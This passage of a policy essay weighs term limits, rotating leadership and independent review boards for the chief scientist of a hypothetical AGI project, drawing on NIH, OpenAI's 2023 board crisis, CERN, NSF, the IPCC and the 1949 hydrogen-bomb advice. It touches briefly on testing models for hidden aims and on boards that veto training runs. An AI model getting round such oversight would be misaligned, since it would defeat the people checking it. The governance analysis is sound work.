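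NIH used to rely on search committees that included outside scientists. Sources close to the agency told Undark that it had not formed such committees for the latest round of appointments. A close friend of the vice president became head of the environmental health institute without any apparent search. Mark Histed, an NIH scientist and critic of these changes, argues that outside members make it much harder for the White House to force through its own candidate. They should also make it much harder for a chief scientist to force through a protégé.

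### The failed dismissal at OpenAI

NIH's directors could not take their institutes with them when they left, but Sam Altman very nearly could have taken OpenAI's staff with him when its board tried to dismiss him in November 2023. Most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, also lost his seat. According to Fortune (2023), the four remaining directors were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people who did not work for the company. OpenAI (2023) announced the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive.

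Sutskever described the preparations in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document setting out his evidence that Altman was dishonest, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Unlike most appointing bodies, the board therefore had the advantage of a member who worked inside the company and understood its research, a written case and an interim replacement ready to start.

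Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Brockman resigned, hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Microsoft also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, so employees who followed Altman there could probably have continued much of their work. Sutskever changed sides, signing the petition for Altman's return and voting to reinstate him, because he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed. He lost his board seat when Altman returned, and he left OpenAI in May 2024.

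The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). The firm also concluded that the directors had not realised how badly the decision would destabilise the company and had given Altman no chance to respond (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). OpenAI's new leadership published only a summary of the review and had an interest in putting the matter to rest, but Sutskever, who had less reason to flatter that leadership, also admitted that the process "seemed rushed".

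The old board had the legal right to remove Altman but could not get the employees and the main investor to accept its decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the board's brief statement did not satisfy him and that the directors should have told him what had happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. The directors could have briefed Microsoft and senior staff beforehand, but Altman might then have heard of the plan and organised his defence. A term limit avoids this problem because it needs no secrecy, and employees have years to get used to the idea that the leader will leave.

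When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the dispute was about his honesty, which outsiders could understand. A board that dismissed a chief scientist for refusing to abandon a failing alignment method would have to justify a technical judgement, and in a secret project it could not publish the evidence. The project's employees could not threaten to join a rival, but they could stop cooperating, and a government that feared falling behind another country might give in quickly. Other board members would also remember that Ilya Sutskever lost his board seat after voting to dismiss Altman.

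### What happens to a field when its leader dies

Removing a leader may not change the research. When Sutskever left, OpenAI's research director, Jakub Pachocki, replaced him, according to Fortune (2024). An insider may have different ideas from their predecessor, and we can't tell from one case how often that happens. Economists have looked at what happens when eminent scientists die, which lets them study many departures that nobody arranged for scientific reasons.

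The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win acceptance because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, out of 12,935 elite researchers in the United States. The median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

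For each paper that one of these stars had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of their life, the economists used a search algorithm to collect other articles on the same topic. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts and does not use citation links. The economists treated each of the 3,076 collections as a subfield. They built a comparison group of 31,142 subfields around living stars, matching the starting papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the stars by age.

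They compared the change in the number of articles after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. Research topics tend to grow and then fade, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the death some changes that were coming anyway. The two groups had followed similar paths until the deaths, which makes it reasonable to think the loss of the star caused the later gap.

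Articles by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, and articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' increase had fully offset the co-authors' decline. Grants followed the same pattern. Outsiders published about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations, while their output of the least cited papers barely changed.

Most of these authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they were not the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from other areas and mostly did not cite the star. The study found that their papers added new ideas alongside the old ones without radically disrupting what the subfield already believed, which matters if term limits are meant to dislodge a paradigm.

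Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure. The stars had not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and three edited a journal in the five years before their deaths. Consistent with this, outsiders' articles rose by about 18% after the death of a star with above-average grant funding, but by only about 1% after the death of one with less.

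The star's associates mattered as well. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subfields of the most cited stars by how many of each star's former co-authors had sat on grant panels. Outsiders' articles rose by about 14% where few or none had, but did not rise measurably where more had. Outsiders also made smaller gains in subfields where the co-authors held a large share of the grants, or where researchers mostly worked with one another. These are correlations, and many of the differences are not statistically significant. But they point the same way, and they suggest that a departure opens a field only if the leader's associates do not inherit control over who can enter it.

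In an AGI project, the chief scientist's associates would run compute allocation, the hiring committees and the tests. Replacing all of them along with the chief scientist would lose too much knowledge. It might be better for the appointing body, rather than the chief scientist, to fill the posts that control compute and testing, on terms that end at different times from the chief scientist's. A new chief scientist would then work with at least some people who did not owe their positions to the previous one.

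A scheduled exit is very different from a death, and some of the differences weaken the case for term limits. A former chief scientist remains in the building, gives advice and may hope to return. If fame deterred outsiders in the life sciences more than formal power did, giving up the post may do little to encourage them. A scheduled exit also gives the leader years to place allies. Azoulay and colleagues considered whether stars who knew they were dying might do something similar, which they call "intellectual estate planning". Their main results held for both expected and sudden deaths. This is somewhat reassuring, but a dying scientist has less time and energy for such planning than a healthy one with a five-year contract.

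However, a chief scientist has formal powers that most of these stars never had, so taking those powers away might matter more. The greater obstacle to applying the study here is that its outsiders had their own laboratories and could enter a subfield whenever they liked. Nobody could enter a secret AGI project without a job offer and an allocation of compute. Azoulay and colleagues expect that access rules will tend to favour insiders where research needs expensive specialised equipment. They draw no policy conclusions, because keeping outsiders away may have benefits their study could not measure, such as helping a new field build on shared methods. The outsiders' work was also not a clear gain for science as a whole, since they had moved from other topics without raising their total output, and nobody knows what those topics lost.

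### Terms and the pace of AI

CERN and NIH set leadership terms in blocks of five years because physics and medicine move slowly enough for that, but AI may move too fast. One measure of AI progress is the length of task that a system can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in a five-year term and three times in a one-year term. The table shows the effect on a system that can manage one-hour tasks when the chief scientist takes office, along with a slower case in which each doubling takes eight months.

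| Length of term | Doublings (one every 4 months) | Task length at the end | Doublings (one every 8 months) | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 hours | 1.5 | About 3 hours |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 hours, or eight working days | 3 | 8 hours |
| 3 years | 9 | 512 hours, or about three working months | 4.5 | About 23 hours |
| 5 years | 15 | 32,768 hours, or about 16 working years | 7.5 | About 180 hours, or a working month |

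The bottom row is not a forecast, since a trend can break at any point in five years. But even in the slower case, a chief scientist who started by aligning systems that do an hour's work would finish by aligning systems that do a month's work. Methods that rely on people checking a model's answers might work well at the start and fail before the end. A leader chosen for skill with the early systems could still be in charge of the later ones, and be emotionally and professionally invested in the old methods.

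A short term has the opposite problem of leaving too little time for recruitment and long research projects. CERN took 19 months to go from the closing date for applications to the new Director-General's first day, or almost five doublings at the faster pace. A project that took as long to fill a one-year post would have to start looking for each chief scientist before the previous one had taken office. OpenAI's work on reasoning took more than two years to produce convincing results, so a leader with a one-year term might never have started it.

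The chief scientist's authority could expire at a milestone, such as the next major training run, instead of on a fixed date, unless the appointing body voted to extend it. Reviews would then become more or less frequent with the pace of research, and would take place when the choice of alignment method matters most. Under a fixed five-year term, the project's most important decision could come in the second month, long before the next review.

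If a chief scientist's term ends at a milestone, such as a major training run, the chief scientist can influence when it ends. A leader who wanted to stay could postpone the run, split it into several smaller ones, or argue that it was not a major one. If progress stalled, the term might never end. The appointing body could define a major run by the amount of compute, which its own auditors can measure, but a new training method might produce a much more capable model with no increase in compute. A calendar term is far harder to manipulate, although a leader near the end of one might rush a run to finish it before leaving.

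Combining the two rules would deal with most of this. A term could end after two years or at the next training run above a set size, whichever came first, with one renewal allowed. The two-year limit would prevent a leader from staying on by delaying a training run, and the training-run limit would prevent a project from going through several generations of models without a review. Two years is long enough for some unpopular ideas to show results, but it already covers six doublings at the faster pace, which is a lot.

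Whether the chief scientist's term ends before or after the training run also matters. If it ends before, the successor can change the method, but the project has to wait while they learn the plan. If it ends after, a new chief scientist with no stake in the model decides whether the evidence of its safety is good enough. Ending the term after training seems better if the project could accept discarding the model. Otherwise, the new chief scientist would be under great pressure to approve it.

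### The costs of regular turnover

Former NIH directors told Undark that their job takes time to master and that turnover can stall important projects. Story Landis, who ran the neurology institute before Koroshetz, saw no reason to remove a director who was doing well simply because five years had passed, and preferred rigorous reviews. She later said she was coming to favor a 10-year maximum. Koroshetz suggested 10 to 15 years. They were speaking from experience, but about medicine. Ten years at the faster pace would be 30 doublings, and much of what a chief scientist had learned in the first few years would be about obsolete systems.

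Koroshetz also argued that a new director can push staff to try something different. Programme staff at NIH often stay for two decades or more, and he thought their view of science could rest heavily on experience from before they joined. An AGI project would probably have younger staff and higher turnover, but if its researchers could not attend outside conferences or change employers, their ideas might also become outdated quickly.

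Loss of knowledge is probably the easiest drawback to reduce. The project can keep former chief scientists as researchers, as long as they no longer allocate resources, and it can overlap the old and new leaders as CERN does. During the overlap, though, staff may stop listening to the outgoing leader or delay decisions until the new one takes over. The outgoing leader could also commit the project to plans that are hard to undo, such as large contracts for compute designed around one method. Requiring the successor to co-sign major commitments during the handover would guard against this but cause some delay.

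Short-termism is harder to fix. A chief scientist with a two-year term has an incentive to favour work that will look good within two years, and interpretability or formal proofs may take longer. The problem is smaller if research programmes can outlast the person who started them, which requires protecting their budgets as well as limiting the leader's term. Otherwise, a new chief scientist could cancel the minority agenda as easily as the old one could have.

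## Rotating leadership

A term limit does not stop a chief scientist's close ally from taking over. Rotation is a planned succession in which each leader is expected to come from a different school of thought, institute or country than the last. The new leader should also bring different associates. This matters because the study of eminent life scientists suggested that a predecessor's associates can keep a field closed to outsiders.

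Researchers can elect each leader, an organisation can borrow people from outside for a few years, or several leaders can share a post or take turns in it. All three have long histories in science, but the institutions that use them mostly want to share influence among institutes and countries, not among rival paradigms.

### Elected spokespersons in particle physics

CMS and ATLAS are two large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, each run by its own collaboration of universities and laboratories. The head of CMS, called the spokesperson, is responsible for the experiment's scientific and technical direction. *The CMS Constitution* (2015) sets a two-year term for the spokesperson, who cannot stand for re-election.

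The Collaboration Board, which represents the member institutions, elects the leader. Each representative casts one secret vote, however many physicists their institution sends. CERN must agree to the candidates beforehand. The vote normally takes place at least six months before the handover, and the winner attends the main board meetings in the meantime.

A spokesperson has less power than the chief scientist of a directed AGI project would. The spokesperson nominates deputies and most of the coordinators who run areas such as physics and computing, but the Collaboration Board must approve them. Most areas have two coordinators whose terms start a year apart, so a new spokesperson works at first with some coordinators the predecessor chose. The spokesperson decides when the managers cannot agree, but important decisions need the board's approval. The board can remove a spokesperson by a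 two-thirds vote. The CMS Collaboration (2026) still describes the board as the body that makes all major decisions.

The constitution does not require the next spokesperson to come from a different institute or school. CLICdp, a collaboration designing a detector for a proposed CERN collider, calls "a certain degree of rotation" desirable, but its rules limit only how long the chair of its institute board can serve. In practice, the large collaborations often promote from within. Stéphane Willocq, who became head of ATLAS in March 2025, had been deputy to his predecessor, Andreas Hoecker, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Steering ATLAS forward with new management* (2025). Hoecker had served two terms as deputy before his two terms as spokesperson, CERN reported. When the CMS spokesperson left early at the end of 2025 to become a CERN director, the new leadership included his former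 deputy, Anadi Canepa, according to CERN.

Promoting deputies makes sense for a detector, because its next leader has to know how it works. In an AGI project, the same practice could produce a series of leaders from one school of thought. If 60% of the voters favour training on written principles, they can elect a supporter of that method every two years, and the project will keep the same paradigm under leaders of different nationalities.

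The electorate would also be harder to define. Outside institutions employ most CMS physicists, so a spokesperson cannot choose the voters, but an AGI project's staff would include many people the current chief scientist had hired. Giving each team one vote would reduce the advantage of large teams, but the chief scientist might then split supportive teams and merge opposing ones.

CMS does have one strict rotation rule, for the Management Board seats that represent certain groups of countries. A new representative cannot come from a country that has filled the seat in the past four years. An AGI project could similarly bar two chief scientists in a row from the same school of thought. But a candidate's scientific views are much harder to check than their country, and an ambitious candidate could claim a new interest in interpretability shortly before the vote.

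### Officers on loan to the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation funds about a quarter of the federally supported basic research at American colleges and universities. It borrows many of the people who run its grant programmes from those universities. They usually remain employees of their university, serve for up to two years, and can extend to four. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 178 of these "rotators" among 506 programme directors in fiscal year 2016 (*National Science Foundation*, 2018).

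Rotators do the same work as permanent programme directors. They choose outside reviewers, assess proposals and recommend which projects to fund. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) attributes the final funding decision to programme officers, whereas GAO says they make recommendations to a division director. Both accounts give them a lot of influence over what gets funded. In the 2014 fiscal year, NSF's review panels evaluated 48,100 proposals and the agency made about 11,000 new awards.

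NSF wants rotators for their fresh perspectives and their links to working scientists. They may also find it easier to disagree with the agency's leaders, since their careers depend on a university. But their outside ties can create conflicts of interest, because a rotator may have to judge proposals from colleagues, or from people who will later judge the rotator's own work. The Inspector General estimated that rotators cost NSF about $6.7 million more in 2012 than permanent staff would have.

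Nobody appears to have compared the quality or variety of the projects that rotators fund with those that permanent officers fund. NSF had not fully evaluated the programme by 2018, partly because rotators work so closely with permanent staff that their results are hard to separate. The best-known benefit of rotation goes to the rotator's university. Hoenen and Klein studied how returning rotators affect their colleagues there, and describe secondment as a way for the university to gain knowledge and contacts. In a secret AGI project, the same transfer of knowledge would count as a leak.

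Nobody seems to have measured how elected spokespersons or alternating chairs affect the direction of research either. An AGI project could collect some evidence itself by asking borrowed and permanent scientists to rank the same proposals separately, then following what happened to the ones they disagreed on.

NSF also shows how a permanent deputy can matter more than a temporary leader. In November 2017, rotators headed six of its seven research directorates, each with a permanent federal employee as deputy. Two executives told GAO that the pairing worked well. Another employee recalled that when a rotator ran a unit without a permanent partner, inexperience caused inefficiencies for a year.

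A deputy who stays for 15 years while leaders rotate knows the staff, the budget and the reasons for past decisions, and can wait for an inconvenient leader to go. In an AGI project, that deputy could be whoever allocates the compute. A founder could have similar influence without a formal post if the senior staff still went to them for advice. The project needs continuity, so it should probably keep experienced deputies but limit their terms and choose them from a different school than the leader they serve.

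### Shared and alternating chairs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Each of its three working groups has two co-chairs, so people from different groups can lead at the same time. The co-chairs also sit on the IPCC's Bureau, which advises the Panel of governments on scientific matters (IPCC, 2018).

Governments nominate candidates and elect them by secret ballot, with one vote per country. Under the IPCC (2022) election rules, one co-chair in each group must come from a developing country, and at least one from a country ready to host the group's support staff. Each world region also has a quota of Bureau seats. Co-chairs normally serve one term, although the Panel can allow a second.

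Delegates had raised rotating posts and limiting terms as open questions by 2004 (IPCC, 2004). The IPCC adopted the one-term limit only after the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed its procedures in 2010.

An IPCC co-chair's term must be long enough to prepare a full assessment report, which means five to seven years in the current cycle (IPCC, 2023). A new co-chair therefore rarely inherits a half-finished report. An AGI project would have the same advantage if it changed chief scientists at milestones, but its milestones would have to be much closer together.

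The IPCC's quotas would be less useful because they distribute posts by region. Its rules call for scientific qualifications but ignore candidates' scientific views. This suits a body that needs governments to trust its reports, although choosing the current Bureau took 45 rounds of voting, according to IISD's *IPCC Elects New Chair, Bureaux to Guide Its Work*. The member states of an international AGI project would probably want a similar system. They could appoint an American, a French and a Japanese chief scientist in turn and be satisfied that power had rotated, even if all three had trained in the same laboratory and favoured the same alignment method.

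At Germany's Max Planck institutes, several directors usually run an institute together, and one of them serves as managing director. At the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies (MPIfG), the directors rotate this role every two years, according to MPIfG (2012). The president of the Max Planck Society makes the formal appointment and can revoke it for good cause. At the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology, the directors elect one of themselves to the role, usually also for two years.

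The managing director has little power over anyone else's research. At the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences, the managing director carries out the directors' joint decisions and manages daily business. Each director at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research heads a department, according to its *Board of Directors* page. Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974), a director has the right and the duty to manage the area assigned on appointment. A biochemist can therefore hand the post to a physicist without worrying that the physicist will close the biochemistry department. This protects the variety an institute already has, but changing the managing director does little to open its departments to new ideas.

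### Three schools taking turns

Suppose an AGI project has three alignment schools, one favouring interpretability, one favouring training on written principles, and one favouring formal guarantees. Each holds the post of chief scientist for eight months, starting with the interpretability school. On the first day of its term, that school starts an 18-month programme to test whether its tools can detect hidden aims in the project's largest model.

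The programme must survive two handovers, after months 8 and 16, each to a leader who prefers another method. If each new leader is as likely to cancel it as to keep it, it has a one in four chance of finishing. If each keeps it with 80% probability, the chance of finishing is still only 64%. Starting the programme later in its own school's turn does not help, because it would still run under both other schools.

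The new leaders might instead pause the programme, expecting the interpretability school to resume it when its turn comes again. The table compares a pause at every handover with a programme that no incoming leader can interfere with.

| Months | School in charge | Work completed if rivals pause it | Work completed if it is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Interpretability | 8 months | 8 months |
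| 9–16 | Written principles | 8 months | 16 months |
| 17–24 | Formal guarantees | 8 months | 18 months, finished in month 18 |
| 25–32 | Interpretability | 16 months | Finished |
| 33–48 | The other two schools | 16 months | Finished |
| 49–56 | Interpretability | 18 months, finished in month 50 | Finished |

Even this assumes that the team stays together and can restart immediately. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI can complete will also have doubled 12 times by month 50, and the original model will be mainly of historical interest.

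A sensible leader would foresee this and start only work they could finish in eight months. The project might then drift towards quick behavioural tests, even under an interpretability researcher, without anyone choosing that paradigm.

Longer turns of 18 months could let the interpretability programme finish before the first handover, but the formal guarantees school would then wait three years for its first turn. That is nine doublings at the same pace, and the project might have built AGI by then.

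### What to protect from the incoming leader

Rotation helps only if a new chief scientist cannot cancel the programmes that the previous one started or deprive them of resources. It therefore depends on some form of reserved compute budget. Each programme also needs to keep its staff, its access to the model it is studying and the measure of success that the project agreed at the start, because a new leader who could not cut the compute could still move the three best researchers or declare that only behavioural results count.

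This would leave the new leader with plenty to do. Suppose each school starts one 18-month programme when its turn begins, and each programme uses 10% of the project's compute. Two or three programmes would be running at any time once the cycle is under way. The chief scientist would control the other 70–80% of the compute and the plan for the main training runs. As at a Max Planck institute, each school would keep its own team while the shared post changed hands.

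Someone must still be able to stop a failing programme. Each programme could agree on a midpoint test, with the appointing body deciding whether it has passed. Leaving the decision to the three schools would be risky, since each would soon need the others' goodwill. They might let one another's failing programmes continue, much as the directors of the Human Brain Project had reason not to question one another's funding.

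The list could also entrench the schools on it. If the founding agreement gave turns only to these three, supporters of a better approach that appeared in the second year could not become chief scientist. The appointing body could review the list every cycle, but the existing schools would share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

Rotation also cannot guarantee that the right person is in charge at the most important moment. The project might develop a dangerously powerful model during any school's turn, and a school could rush or delay a training run to make it fall within its own turn. The project could require the heads of the other two schools to approve its largest runs and any deployment. Each would then have a veto, so the appointing body would have to settle deadlocks, and it would need scientific advice from people outside the three schools.

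## Independent scientific review boards

When schools of alignment research disagree, the appointing body needs advice from scientists whom the chief scientist did not choose. It can get this from a review board, a panel of scientists outside the chief scientist's chain of command that judges the research programme, either as an adviser or with binding authority over certain decisions. Merely having a board achieves little. The Human Brain Project had internal and external advisory boards, and Henry Markram belonged to all of them.

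### What a board is made of

Petropoulos et al. and Hastings-Woodhouse both want independent experts to watch over an AGI project, but disagree about who should choose the experts and what powers they would have.

In the CERN for AI blueprint, members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the member states' approval, and leave at different times to preserve institutional memory. This stops management from choosing its own reviewers, but it lets the board perpetuate its own views. Suppose five of nine members favour training on written principles and four favour interpretability. If the whole board votes on each nomination, the five can fill every vacancy with an ally, and their side will hold all nine seats after one full rotation. If each departing member names a successor, the split stays at five to four, but supporters of an approach that emerged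 after the board's founding may never win a seat. The states could reject a nominee, but they would first have to know which approach the nominee favoured and why it mattered.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let politicians choose the board's members, but only from qualified people. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same political party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable candidates. An AGI project could adapt the party limit so that no school of thought on alignment held more than three of five seats. A candidate's publications and past employers would give a rough idea of their school.

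The board's access to information matters as much as its membership. Hastings-Woodhouse would give members the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have, and the board could order technical teams to report to it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the most strategic matters, not day-to-day processes. This is a sensible way to limit bureaucracy, but if a chief scientist cut a team's compute gradually, each cut would look like a day-to-day matter. To notice the pattern, the board would need the monthly allocation records and the proposals that leadership had rejected.

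The two plans also differ in when boards would be consulted. Petropoulos and colleagues would bring in the experts early, when a Programme Panel recommends whether to approve each new programme. Under the other plan, the main consultations would come before risky steps in a model's development and use. The project would need the board's permission before training began, again after the main phase of training, before staff used the model for their own research, and whenever the model was to receive access to more systems or data. Neither plan requires the leadership to consult a board before closing a research programme.

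At each of these checkpoints, the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted to accept the technical teams' safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the fraction. If it were two-thirds, a board of five would need four votes, so two sceptical members could stop a training run. She suggests simple majorities for decisions that are less risky and easy to reverse, such as approving a new evaluation technique.

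This power would do a lot to promote caution but much less to help a neglected line of research. A board that can forbid a training run cannot make the chief scientist give the interpretability team more compute. It could help indirectly by rejecting safety cases that rest only on behavioural tests, because the leadership would then have to fund other kinds of evidence. But two dissatisfied members could block a model for years without agreeing on what evidence would satisfy them, even if other members accepted behavioural tests.

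A board that cannot veto decisions can still have the right to a response to its recommendations. The Department of Energy must give the nuclear safety board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it does not have to accept them. If a chief scientist has to explain in writing why the project is not following a recommendation, the appointing body can later compare the explanation with what happened. Petropoulos and colleagues do not include a duty to reply to the Mission Alignment Board's audits.

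The table compares these boards with two committees from the early American nuclear programme. One of them, the General Advisory Committee, became the best-known example of scientific advisers whose government ignored them.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What it may see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee (1946 law) | The president | The law guarantees no access | Advise |
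| Military Liaison Committee (1946 law) | The Secretaries of War and Navy | Everything about military uses of atomic energy | Advise, and appeal through the secretaries to the president |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Nuclear weapons facilities | Make recommendations that the department must answer |
| Mission Alignment Board (proposed) | Member states at first, then members propose successors | Strategic matters that it audits | Advise and publish parts of its audits |
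| Hastings-Woodhouse's board (proposed) | Modelled on presidential appointment with Senate consent | The same as on-site contractors | Block training runs and internal uses of models |

### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some scientists and members of Congress wanted to respond by building the "Super", a far more powerful weapon now known as the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an all-out effort to build it.

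The committee was highly distinguished. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired it, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi were members. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave it nine civilian members with six-year terms, with three terms ending every two years, so a president who filled the vacancies on schedule could replace six of the nine members in four years. The committee elected its own chairman and had to meet at least four times a year.

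It could advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters, but the Act did not entitle it to information or to a reply. Congress gave more power to the armed forces' Military Liaison Committee. The Commission had to keep that committee fully informed about military uses of atomic energy. The committee could also object to anything the Commission did, planned to do or failed to do by going to the Secretaries of War and Navy, and either of them could take the matter to the president.

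The scientists also limited themselves. They employed no staff except a part-time secretary, asked the Commission to arrange their meetings with laboratory directors, and increasingly let it set their agenda. They thought their advice would be useful only if the Commission understood and accepted it. These limits probably earned them trust, but they also learned about the programme mostly from the agency they were advising, and they later thought they had left some technical problems too long.

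Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. In its letter to the Commission, the committee listed the diplomats, intelligence staff and military officers it had consulted (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The list included none of the scientists who wanted to build the Super.

No member would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They also believed the bomb would be a weapon for killing civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, recommended an unqualified commitment never to develop it. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing" but wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. The committee attached both opinions to its report. It also recommended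 alternatives such as producing more fissionable material and making atomic weapons suitable for battlefield use.

The Commission passed this advice on faithfully. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) sent President Harry Truman the commissioners' memorandum, which recorded the committee's six-to-two split and had its letter attached. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, and two other commissioners opposed the weapon. The remaining two wanted to approach the Soviet Union in secret first and develop the bomb if that failed. A majority of the commissioners therefore agreed with their scientific advisers, which most advisory boards cannot expect.

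The Super's supporters had other ways to reach the president. According to the memorandum, members of a congressional subcommittee had returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about starting immediately, and several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". According to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by recommending strategic policy. The complaint had some basis, because the Act limited the committee to scientific and technical matters and the majority had argued about world opinion and deterrence. However, the Commission had asked a question that nobody could answer on technical grounds alone.

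Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, announcing that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) gave his duty to defend the country as the reason and did not discuss the committee's objections. In a letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) cited a report by a special committee of the National Security Council and told the Commission and the Department of Defense to decide the scale and pace of the work together. After significant advances in the research, Foster, the acting secretary of defense, asked in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* for the same special committee to reevaluate the effort.

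A few months after the decision, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman because he had opposed the programme he was now advising, but the Commission's new chairman refused, according to an essay called *The Oppenheimer Case*. The government later accused him of slowing the work through lack of enthusiasm, among other charges, and he lost his security clearance. At the hearing, a lawyer pressed him on whether the majority had opposed only a crash effort. Oppenheimer conceded that its written opinion "opposed the program", but said the committee had told the Commission that this could not be a permanent, unqualified position, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. After 1954, scientists who joined a board could see that the government might use their advice against them.

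Events have supported some of the committee's judgements. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, well within the five years the members had thought likely. The majority had been less confident about the Soviet Union, writing that it was "by no means certain" to build such a weapon within a decade, but the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in less than four years.

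In 1975 the physicist Herbert York concluded that the committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb had been basically correct, according to Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would have kept the country safe even if the Soviet Union had built the weapon first, and that the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer to build it without the 1952 test to spur it. His conclusion can't be tested, but he could examine the committee's argument only because the committee had written down its reasons and the government had eventually declassified them.

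### Whether expert boards favour the mainstream

Eminent scientists on a review board may share the assumptions that made them eminent. If so, the board would give the chief scientist's paradigm a second endorsement without protecting anyone who disagreed.

A scientific board with a veto protects only the research it wants to protect. The hydrogen bomb illustrates this, although few people would choose it as an example of neglected research that deserved protection. In 1949 it was a minority agenda, in the sense that the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee did not want to pursue it. If the committee had held binding authority, the programme would have ended, even though its members thought the weapon would probably work. Their objections were largely moral, so the case does not show that they misjudged an unfamiliar idea.

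The mediators in the Human Brain Project sided with an excluded field, cognitive neuroscience. But that field was already well established in universities across Europe and was a minority agenda only inside the project, which Markram's group controlled, so a panel drawn from the wider field naturally supported it. Outside experts can correct a project that has drifted away from its discipline, but they are less likely to help when an idea is unpopular everywhere. If a directed AGI project employed most of the world's leading researchers, there might be hardly any outside experts left to review it.

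In the study of eminent life scientists, subfields opened up less after a star's death when more of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to keep the chief scientist's former collaborators off the board.

The choice of experts for an AI review board may determine its conclusions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts differed in how dangerous they thought AI was. She reports that machine learning researchers in general also estimate the risks differently from people who work directly on safety. A board of the most cited machine learning researchers would therefore judge the risks differently from a board of safety specialists, and a government could present either as an expert board.

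Hastings-Woodhouse prefers board members with specific knowledge of catastrophic risks and names organisations that employ such people, including METR and Redwood Research. These members would already have considered the main danger, but their own methods could become the board's standard. METR, for example, evaluates what models can do, so a board with several of its staff might find a behavioural test easier to judge than a formal proof. The project could reduce this risk by recruiting members who have worked on different kinds of evidence, including at least one who thinks the favoured approach will fail.

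Even a varied board can make cautious choices if it averages its members' opinions. Suppose five members give two proposals marks out of ten. An unusual interpretability proposal gets 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3, and a modest extension of the favoured method gets 6 from everyone. The modest proposal wins by 6 to 5.4, although nobody thought it was excellent. A rule that let any two members keep a proposal in the programme would save the unusual one. It would also let through some bad ideas, so the project would have to limit how often members could use it.

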